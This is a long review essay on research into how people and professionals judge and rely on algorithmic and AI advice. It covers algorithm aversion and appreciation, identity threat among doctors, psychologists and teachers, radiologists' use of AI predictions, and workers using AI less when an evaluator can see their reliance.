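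If people discounted the algorithm to protect their self-image, they should have rated it lower when it competed with them than when it competed with a stranger. But people comparing it with themselves gave it 3.72 out of 5 for confidence, and people comparing it with a stranger gave it 3.80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups differed in their confidence in the human. The first group gave their own forecasts 2.86, while the second gave a stranger's 2.53. This looks like ordinary overconfidence, and some of it may be reasonable, because a person knows that she will try hard but cannot know that an anonymous online worker will.

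Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals in American national security. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, including Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. Lay people relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from humans, but the professionals relied little on either, which made their forecasts less accurate. They forecast about as well as lay people when the advice came from humans, and worse when it came from the algorithm, because the lay people used it.

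If these professionals had felt threatened by machines in particular, they should have discounted the algorithm's advice more than advice from people. Their behaviour is more consistent with confidence in their own judgment, although they would have behaved the same way if their professional identity made them resist advice from anyone. The groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and about half of the lay people were women.

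People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates, and the human advice was the estimate of one of those people. For the best accuracy, participants should have given the average a weight of 1 and the single estimate a weight of 0.5. They actually gave them weights of 0.34 and 0.24, so they showed algorithm appreciation but fell further short of the best weight with the algorithm than with the person.

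### Attempts to repeat the findings

Direct replications of the 2015 result are scarce. One is experiment 3b, in which the same researchers repeated 3a with more participants after getting weaker results in similar earlier studies. *Selecting a study for replication*, which considers whether to repeat the work, reports 1,359 citations of the 2015 paper by February 2023 and at least one replication of experiment 3b, published by Jung and Seiter in 2021.

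The airline experiment by Logg and colleagues repeated only the condition in which nobody had seen any forecasts. Two thirds of its participants chose the model, whereas participants in the original had been roughly indifferent between the model and themselves. This doesn't contradict the main finding of 2015, which concerns what happens after people see errors. Older experiments on that question had conflicting results. In 2002 Dzindolet and colleagues found that people relied more on human judgment once they had seen an automated aid err, but Dijkstra found in 1999 that people kept agreeing with an expert system after it had given them wrong advice.

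In a study of algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues repeated the photograph task with 154 new participants and found weights of 0.50 and 0.35, close to the first result. *In Praise of Computation* reports a more even split among people who faced a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings. About half chose each, and learning something about the algorithm moved many people, though far from all, toward it.

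### What 163 studies have in common

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues tried to reconcile such results in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think that AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual.

They measured the preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), which is conventionally a small effect. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63), a medium effect. For example, people prefer AI for sales forecasts and a human for skin cancer diagnosis, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

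These results don't fit well with a simple identity account. If people resist machines because being outperformed hurts, they should resist most when the machine seems most capable. Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task was impersonal. Experiments that vary how capable the AI seems have had similar results. In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey describes an experiment with 744 participants, who shifted toward an AI adviser when the researchers presented it as highly skilled.

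People still preferred humans when AI seemed capable but the task seemed personal. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* puts this preference at 0.43 after removing eight outliers. In MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Lu attributes such choices partly to a need "to be recognized as a unique individual". That need is loosely related to identity, but a patient who feels overlooked by a machine need not feel outdone by it.

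There are two good replies in defense of the identity account. First, people's low opinion of AI's ability may itself be defensive, which would make perceived capability a result of the threat rather than a rival explanation. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because a group of coders, not the participants, rated AI's capability for each type of task. Second, many participants were patients, customers or job applicants deciding who should serve or assess them. The machine was not competing with them, so their own competence was not in question.

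People showed more appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment, which suggests that competition plays a role, since people who fear losing work may welcome AI less. But countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways, and fear for one's income is not an identity threat.

Results also vary widely around these averages. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed more capable, the supplement's 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some such studies should find a preference for humans. The included articles date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of 0.21 against AI. They argue that consumers' resistance is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers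 study it.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People can also misjudge machines through a faulty inference unrelated to pride. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this human projection, which means assuming that the same tasks are easy or hard for AI as for people.

The assumption works well for people. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong pupil fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak one 20%, while on a hard problem they fail 60% and 90% of the time. If the pupil fails the easy problem, the chance that she is strong drops from 50% to 9% (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20)). If she fails the hard one instead, it drops only to 40%.

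If a program's failures are unrelated to what pupils find hard, a strong version might fail 18% of both easy and hard problems, and a weak version 36%. One failure on either kind of problem would then lower the chance that the program is strong to 33%. A user who applies the pupils' figures to the program will instead put that chance at 9% after seeing it fail an easy problem, and will conclude that the program is hopeless when the evidence supports only mild doubt.

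Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school mathematics problems to study how people predict ChatGPT's performance. An early version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, and ChatGPT's results were not correlated with the share of people who failed each problem. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, but they still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found hard. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered ChatGPT's expected chance of success by about 3 points and a person's by 6.5. They also lost more faith in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

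Projection can make people rely on AI too much as well as too little. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned problems to a human or to AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. Given ten easy and ten hard problems, humans alone would solve about 10 and AI alone about 13, but assigning the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to AI would solve more than 14. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants who worked with a humanlike AI assigned it every problem, compared with 15% of those who worked with the same AI presented as a "black box". A wish to protect their self-image would not lead people to give a machine the work that humans do better.

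A field experiment found that projection can also turn people away. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. Asked which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to install one, or a stranger mistake by recommending a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones. Few people in either group then used the chatbot (1.3% and 3.3%).

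Parents may well feel that a machine that gives parenting advice intrudes on their role, but random assignment should have made that feeling equally common in the two groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference. People also do not always underrate AI compared with themselves. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own, and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others even after seeing evidence that it was not.

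Dreyfuss and Raux suggest projection could help explain why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation. Projection might partly explain the 2015 result if participants saw the model miss badly on students whose cases looked obvious, but nobody measured which errors looked obvious to them. Projection and defensiveness could also work together. Someone who wants to dismiss a machine can point to a silly mistake, and will convince others more easily because they also take such mistakes as a sign of low intelligence.

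### How much is left for identity threat

Threats to personal competence can explain only a little of lay forecasters' resistance to algorithms. The best available estimate of the most they could explain is the 22-point gap between choosing oneself and choosing a stranger over the algorithm, at least for people who have not yet seen the algorithm's record. Overconfidence probably accounts for much of that gap, since participants rated the algorithm almost equally in both cases. Participants who saw the algorithm make errors also lost confidence in it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) derives even the overriding of a better algorithm from a worker's concern for reputation alone, without any threat to self-image.

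People may still have felt that the algorithm threatened humanity's standing, because a stranger is still human. This might explain why people who were equally confident in the model and the person tended to bet on the person. However, large majorities chose an algorithm over a stranger before seeing either perform, which suggests that any loyalty to other humans is weak or appears only after people see the algorithm fail.

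The experiments provide much less evidence about professionals. Hardly anyone's identity depends on ranking states by airline passengers, so these tasks could pose a mild threat at most. The national security professionals had more at stake, but they chose how far to follow advice without first learning that an algorithm had outperformed them. No participants were told that a machine was better at work central to their identity, and none of the experiments tested whether self-affirmation changed how people judged such evidence.

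## Doctors, psychologists and teachers working with AI

Doctors, psychologists and teachers have more of their identity at stake in their judgments than volunteers in a forecasting experiment. In surveys, health professionals who feel threatened by AI say they are less willing to work with it. But in experiments, many doctors and teachers too readily followed faulty advice that they believed came from an AI system.

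### Surveys of threat and resistance

For their early study *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between autumn 2017 and spring 2019. Participants read about Sherlock, an imaginary program modelled on IBM's Watson. Sherlock ranks the possible treatments for a patient and supports its advice with research. Participants also read that 90% of its recommendations agreed with those of renowned tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment.

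The researchers measured two threats to professional identity. Threat to recognition concerns expertise and status, and participants rated, for example, the fear that physicians "may lose their expert status". Threat to capabilities concerns physicians' work, including their autonomy, influence over decisions and ability to care for patients. Participants also rated self-threat, or how much using Sherlock would make them feel less competent, less unique or less worthy. Resistance meant not wanting Sherlock to change how they ordered tests, made decisions, dealt with people at work, or worked in general.

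People who felt more threatened were more resistant. Resistance had a correlation of 0.53 with threat to capabilities, 0.49 with self-threat and 0.38 with threat to recognition (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The paper's abstract describes the link with self-threat as negative, but the reported correlation is positive. When the researchers analysed threat to capabilities and threat to recognition together, only threat to capabilities predicted resistance. They concluded that fear of losing recognition leads to resistance only by making people feel personally diminished.

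Students felt more threatened than practising physicians and were more resistant:

| Average rating | Students | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.13 |
| Threat to recognition (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| Threat to capabilities (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.72 |
| Self-threat (1 to 6) | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| Familiarity with such systems (1 to 5) | 1.75 | 2.32 |

The physicians felt less threatened than the students, though they should have felt more threatened if a long-established professional identity made people more defensive. Jussupow and colleagues suggest that experienced physicians believe they have skills that AI cannot replace, while students have yet to develop them. Students also have practical reasons to worry, because they have a whole career ahead of them and must still choose a specialty. The comparison is rough because the study included few physicians, and hardly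 any of them worked in radiology or pathology, where AI was already common.

The scales also measure more than threats to identity. A physician could agree with one item in the capabilities scale, the fear that physicians will be "less able to treat their patients well", purely out of concern for patients. Other items resemble the questions about resistance. Someone who fears that physicians will lose control over medical decisions will probably also say that she doesn't want Sherlock to change how she makes them, so some of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The survey did not test how people judge evidence of a machine's superiority. A program that agrees with specialists 90% of the time has not outperformed them, and the researchers did not measure how accurate participants thought it was.

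In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) used similar scales with 201 psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) between March and July 2025. About a third were fully qualified, and most of the rest were trainees. The researchers first predicted people's intention to use generative AI, such as ChatGPT, from how useful they found it, how easy they found it to use, and how far colleagues and supervisors encouraged it. These three factors explained 78.3% of the variance in intention. Adding either threat to professional capabilities or self-threat raised this only to 78.7%.

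Each threat was still reliably associated with intention. If two psychologists gave the same answers about usefulness, ease and encouragement, but one scored a standard deviation higher on threat to capabilities, the model predicted that her intention to use AI would be 0.20 standard deviations lower. For self-threat, the difference was 0.16. A difference of one standard deviation in perceived usefulness corresponded to a difference of nearly 0.7 in intention. When the researchers put both threats into one model, neither was reliably associated with intention. The two overlapped so much that the researchers could not separate their effects.

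Identity threat may still be important despite the small gain in explained variance. A psychologist who feels threatened may defensively decide that AI is not very useful, and her reluctance would then appear in the model as an effect of perceived usefulness. But it is just as possible that she tried a chatbot and found it useless.

Of the 146 participants who explained in their own words why they did not use AI in clinical work, 70 mentioned ethical concerns, mostly about confidentiality, and 36 mentioned a lack of trust, usually because AI had given them false information. Pye and colleagues classed the answers of another 36 as threats to professional identity. This group included 12 people with concerns about authenticity, some of whom felt that using AI would be like cheating, and 21 who worried about their professional capabilities, mainly about losing skills.

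Professionals who fear that using AI will erode their skills may be right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI was 28% before it was introduced and 22% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but a psychologist who knew of the study would have a reason for caution unrelated to her self-image.

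### Which way the cause runs

Surveys like these cannot show that threat causes resistance. People who dislike AI for other reasons, such as its mistakes, may come to see it as a threat to their work because they expect their employers to impose it on them. Threat and resistance may also have a common cause. Suppose that general pessimism about computers in medicine correlates at 0.7 with both self-threat and resistance. If nothing else connects the two, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the figure Jussupow and colleagues found, even if relieving the threat would do nothing to reduce resistance.

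Researchers can adjust for a common cause only if they have measured it. Jussupow and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with similar systems, but not for participants' beliefs about the program's accuracy. Those beliefs may matter, since Pye and colleagues cite a study in which physicians and medical students who trusted an AI system more also felt less threatened by it. Trust may reduce the threat, or people who feel secure may find it easier to trust. A statistical analysis showing that one threat acts through another can't settle the direction of cause, because it assumes one from the start.

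Another weakness of surveys of intentions is that professionals may not act as they say they will. Experiments that record their decisions avoid this problem.

### Physicians who trusted a false classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system was wrong. Each physician imagined seeing 60 patients with a rare disease, who could be given a drug still under development. The physicians read that the AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

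The classification was false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

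| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
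| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the classification when choosing whom to treat, and most still believed it after seeing 60 results. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug worked fairly well. Members of the public had made these mistakes in an earlier study by the same researchers.

The physicians' own choices helped to mislead them. In the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, but only because more of them received the drug. A physician who noticed the difference without allowing for this would think the AI had been right. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, about 16 of whom would have recovered. That left only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. She could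 still have discovered the truth by combining both groups, since about 25 of her 60 patients went untreated and about 18 of those would have recovered.

These are ordinary errors in learning about cause and effect, and they led the physicians to trust the machine too much. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability made a significant difference to how closely they followed its classification. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians with a better opinion of AI to follow it more closely.

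In practice, doctors would know much more about their patients. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI system, so the physicians could reasonably have assumed that someone had. No group received the same classification from a human colleague, so the physicians may have believed it for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Teachers who let harsh marks stand

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did compare AI with a human colleague. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work in their own subject, with a checklist stating which of its five elements were correct. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work with four correct elements, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw work with only one, which deserved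 2, so the mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 points with the AI label. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

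Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks were attributed to AI than when they were attributed to a colleague, the opposite of what we would expect if they were defensive about AI. This difference was modest compared with the three-point mistake in the suggested mark, and teachers left much of that mistake uncorrected in both cases.

On a scale from −5 to +5, the same teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Megalokonomou said in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". A survey of these teachers would have suggested that they resisted AI, but in practice some of them deferred to it.

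Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of ability. In their analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. This explanation is tentative because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark. They also rated AI as less able than a colleague, even when it was harsh. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between some of these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

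The experiments with physicians and teachers are strong evidence against the claim that professionals are generally defensive about AI. Van Zyl also cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) showed automation bias in their diagnoses, meaning they relied too heavily on the model's advice.

The two experiments are weaker evidence about identity threat itself, because nobody told the physicians or teachers that AI was better than they were. In both, the machine made a suggestion and the professional made the final decision, which may pose little threat to anyone's standing. A doctor could accept a program's suggestions and still resent an article claiming that it diagnoses better than she does.

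### How good the evidence of superiority was

Whether that doctor is being defensive depends partly on how good the article's evidence is, and for years such evidence was usually weak. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, with expert clinicians at reading medical images. Physician's Weekly reported that the reviewers found only two published randomised trials and 81 studies without randomisation. Nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only six tested the program in a real-world setting. Half of the studies compared it with four experts or fewer. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias, and over 90% of the studies did not give other researchers full access to their data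 and code.

Readers should be more cautious about a result from a study at high risk of bias, though the result may still be true. In the earlier example, careless research groups had a 50% chance of wrongly reporting that a machine was better, and careful ones 10%. If the 58 studies at high risk of bias were careless and the other 23 careful, a study picked at random would have had a 39% chance of a false favourable result. A doctor who started with a 10% probability that the machine was better should have raised it to about 21% after one favourable study, compared with 50% if every study had been careful. The error rates are invented, but they show how a doctor in 2020 could reasonably have remained unconvinced after reading a favourable study.

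Research on language models has since grown enormously, but its main weakness remains. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help find and sort 4,609 studies of these models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and only 1,048 used data from real patients. Of the studies using real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials.

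A written case is usually easier than a real patient, because its writer has already picked out the facts that matter. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review of 31 studies, found that 21 of them used invented or specially selected cases, 12 made no comparison with experts, and 24 did not hide from evaluators which answers came from AI. Evaluators who know the source may favour AI because it is new, or mark it down if they feel threatened by it.

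Some newer studies avoid this last problem. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, and the physicians who rated the answers did not know who or what had written them. But medical research also lags behind the technology. The study appeared in July 2026 and tested models from the first half of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3. A doctor may therefore be right that a study is weak and still underestimate current systems.

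Even if AI is more accurate than doctors, doctors may not become more accurate by using it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of studies in which clinicians worked with language models. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI. AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual errors remained common, at rates of roughly 26% to 36%. The psychologists who told Pye and colleagues that they did not trust AI because it makes things up therefore had good reason to be concerned.

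A randomised trial reported in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators had cleared for medical use. It did not make diagnoses of rheumatic disease more accurate, but it reduced the time needed for each case. A doctor could cite this trial to argue that such a tool would not improve her diagnoses, but not that it would be no help at all.

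### Why radiologists gained little from a better algorithm

The most detailed study of how specialists use a program more accurate than they are is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They estimated the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. Agarwal and colleagues compared these estimates with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

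Before starting, these radiologists read that an earlier version of the AI had matched or surpassed board-certified radiologists, and they looked at 50 example cases with the AI's predictions. In the experiment, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' judgment by 4%, so they could make good use of some additional information.

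When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates were on average 18% closer to those predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but made those who would have confidently ruled out a condition less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, an error they call automation neglect. Radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

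Suppose a condition is as likely to be present as absent, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients who have it. The odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The AI also reports 75%. If it has responded only to the same shadow, its report adds no information and she should stay at 75%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. If she also gives it half the weight, which in the researchers' model means multiplying by the square root of 3 instead, she reaches about 84%, which is still too high. But if the AI's 75% comes from a separate sign that she missed, 90% is correct and 84% is too low.

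Identity threat could explain why radiologists gave the AI too little weight, since a radiologist who is proud of her own skill may rely on it too much. But it does not explain why she would count the same evidence twice, or why an uncertain AI prediction would move her away from a correct judgment. Few participants seem to have denied the AI's competence outright. In a closing survey, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the effects were similar when the researchers offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy.

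Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. They did not measure identity threat or give any radiologist the same probabilities from a human colleague. That comparison matters because the American national security professionals in the earlier advice experiments gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and radiologists may likewise undervalue any second opinion. If so, easing a threat from AI would barely change how they use its predictions, and training them to recognise when the AI has detected something they have not might help more.

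## Online workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an evaluator

Concern about how they look to others could lead people to ignore advice they believe is good. A radiologist who almost always agrees with a program may be right to do so, but her head of department might question whether the hospital needs her. David Almog of Northwestern University tested for this concern by varying whether workers' reliance on AI was visible to someone with a say in their next contract.

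### The field experiment

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The job took about 30 minutes and paid $10. Workers labelled 50 blurred photographs by choosing from 16 categories, such as "bear", "clock" and "truck". After each choice they saw an AI's answer and, if it differed from theirs, could switch to it.

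Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people. Almog included this warning because research on algorithm aversion suggested that a single silly mistake might destroy workers' trust. Workers also knew that the firm, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist, would invite 30% of them back to do the same task for $20.

Almog randomly assigned a third of the workers to a private group. The specialist would see only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. For the other workers, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers read that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same task again with the AI's help. If they believed this, they had no reason to hide their reliance on the AI.

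Workers still relied on the AI less when the specialist could see that reliance. They switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% in the private group. In rounds where the AI disagreed with them, the share fell from 64% to 56%. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

The workers whose reliance was visible did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated what would have happened if the private group had rejected a random 14% of the advice it accepted. The private group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's gain of 20.3.

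Almog's model of the decision shows why accuracy suffers. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever she is less confident in her own answer than in the AI's. If she expects the evaluator to penalise switching, she will switch only when

confidence in her own answer < confidence in the AI's answer − expected penalty for switching

Suppose a worker thinks the AI's answer is 85% likely to be right, and she expects each switch to the AI's answer to lower her score by a tenth as much as a wrong answer would. She will switch only if she is less than 75% sure of her own answer. If she is 80% sure, she will keep her answer even though she thinks the AI's is more likely to be right.

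### An attempt to reassure workers

Half of the workers whose reliance was visible also read that the firm had assured the specialist that every candidate had been carefully screened and had a good record on Upwork. Almog expected this to reduce the effect of visibility, because a specialist who already thinks well of a worker has less reason to infer anything from her use of AI. The reassurance made no detectable difference. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points among workers who read it and by 4.0 among those who did not. Some workers later said that the message had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using the AI less.

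The message did not address whether the specialist minded people using AI, so a more direct message might have worked better. It also differed a lot from self-affirmation, because it concerned the specialist's opinion of the workers and gave them no new reason to think well of themselves.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one compliment for the public feedback on their Upwork profiles. In the private group, 57% chose a sentence about their effort, 31% one about their skill, and 12% one about confidence in their own judgment. The other workers expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and 26% chose the sentence about confidence. This suggests that they worried about seeming unsure of themselves, but the instructions may have encouraged that choice by warning that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and suggesting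 that the chosen sentence could help address this.

### The same effect with no contract at stake

Workers on Upwork could lose money if the specialist thought badly of them. In an earlier preregistered experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog removed that risk. The 220 participants did the same kind of task with an AI of the same accuracy, and earned a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone then joined a one- to two-minute video call to learn the result. Half knew in advance that the caller (Almog) would also compare their use of the AI with the average participant's.

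| | Video-call experiment | Upwork experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 220 | 449 |
| What the observer's opinion could affect | Nothing | Chance of a second job |
| Switched to the AI's answer, reliance private | 44.0% | 30.5% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, reliance visible | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy, reliance private | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Final accuracy, reliance visible | 78.2% | 76.4% |

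Participants therefore gave up part of their chance of a bonus to look better to a stranger they would probably never meet again. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one.

In this experiment the effect came mainly from participants who were not white, while white participants hardly reacted. That comparison was exploratory and the groups were small. The Upwork experiment had twice as many participants and showed no sign that the effect depended on ethnicity, so the earlier difference may have been due to chance.

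### What identity and image each predict

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, by Gregory Weitzner, models how concern for reputation leads workers to overrule an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Suppose workers and an algorithm make yes-or-no forecasts, and their errors are unrelated. Half of the workers are skilled and right 90% of the time, the other half are right 60% of the time, and the algorithm is right 80% of the time. The firm does best if only skilled workers overrule the algorithm. But then a manager would know that any worker who overruled it was skilled, while a worker who followed it would have only a 43% chance of being skilled. Unskilled workers would then look better if they overruled it too. If they did so every time they disagreed, overruling would become a sign of low skill, so in the model they do it only some of the time.

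An identity account makes different predictions, most clearly that workers will resist the AI's answer even when nobody is watching, because accepting it hurts their opinion of themselves. Workers who worry only about other people's opinions would use it freely in private and hold back in public.

In the Upwork study, workers in the private group would have been right 85% of the time if they had always taken the AI's answer, 5.9 percentage points more often than they were. Accuracy was a further 2.7 points lower among workers whose reliance on AI was visible, so visibility accounts for a little under a third of their total shortfall. Injured pride might explain some of the rest, but so might overconfidence. Workers' first answers were right only 55% of the time, and they got no feedback on their accuracy as they worked. Some workers in the private group may also have felt watched, since they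 knew the firm was recording their answers.

The accounts also predict different beliefs about the AI. Identity threat should produce competence denial, so a threatened worker should underrate the AI's accuracy even in a confidential answer. A worker with only image concerns should estimate it correctly in confidence, though she might belittle the AI in front of others. Almog preregistered choices, accuracy and response times as outcomes, but not beliefs about the AI. Both groups had the same information about the AI, but observed workers might have come to doubt it because doubt made it easier to overrule.

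One result from the video-call experiment counts against that possibility. Only 38 of the participants who expected a review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI's advice, compared with 55 of the others. People who had convinced themselves not to trust the AI should have been content to ignore its advice, but these participants seem to have known that they were passing up good advice.

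If identity threat causes the resistance, a self-affirmation exercise should lead people to rate the AI more fairly and use it more, even when alone. If image concern is the cause, the effect should depend on what they stand to lose. An Upwork worker who does the exercise by writing about her children would have as much reason as before to avoid switching, because the exercise doesn't change what the specialist will see. In the video-call experiment, people risked only embarrassment, which affirmation might make easier to bear, since Steele's theory covers threats to how others see us. People would then use the AI more when observed without changing their opinion of it, and a researcher who measured only use could mistake this for a fall in competence denial. Neither of Almog's experiments included an affirmation exercise.

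The experiments also do not rule out that observation itself threatened workers' self-image. A worker who knows that someone is counting her switches may find it harder to ignore how often the AI corrects her. Others may have taken the count as a hint about what the firm wanted, since the firm reported it to an evaluator. No group received the same advice from a human colleague, so the results do not show whether workers were embarrassed to rely on AI in particular or to change their answers at all.

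### Whether observers judge AI users harshly

Workers have good reason to be cautious if evaluators penalise people who use AI. Almog tested this by asking 93 of the rehired workers to score 20 profiles showing other workers' accuracy and reliance on the AI. The evaluators' pay depended partly on how accurate a partner would be in the next session, and they were most likely to be paired with the workers they scored highest. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. These evaluators had all worked under observation themselves.

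The penalty may have been partly a reasonable inference, since someone who reaches 80% accuracy with little help must have given more correct first answers than someone who reaches it with a lot of help. But even by these standards, workers in the main experiment were too cautious. Switching 4.3 percentage points less often would have raised their scores by about 1.5 points (4.3 × 0.36), while the 2.7 points of accuracy they lost would have lowered their scores by 2.7. They would have impressed their fellow workers more by using the AI as freely as the private group did, though they could not have known these weights in advance.

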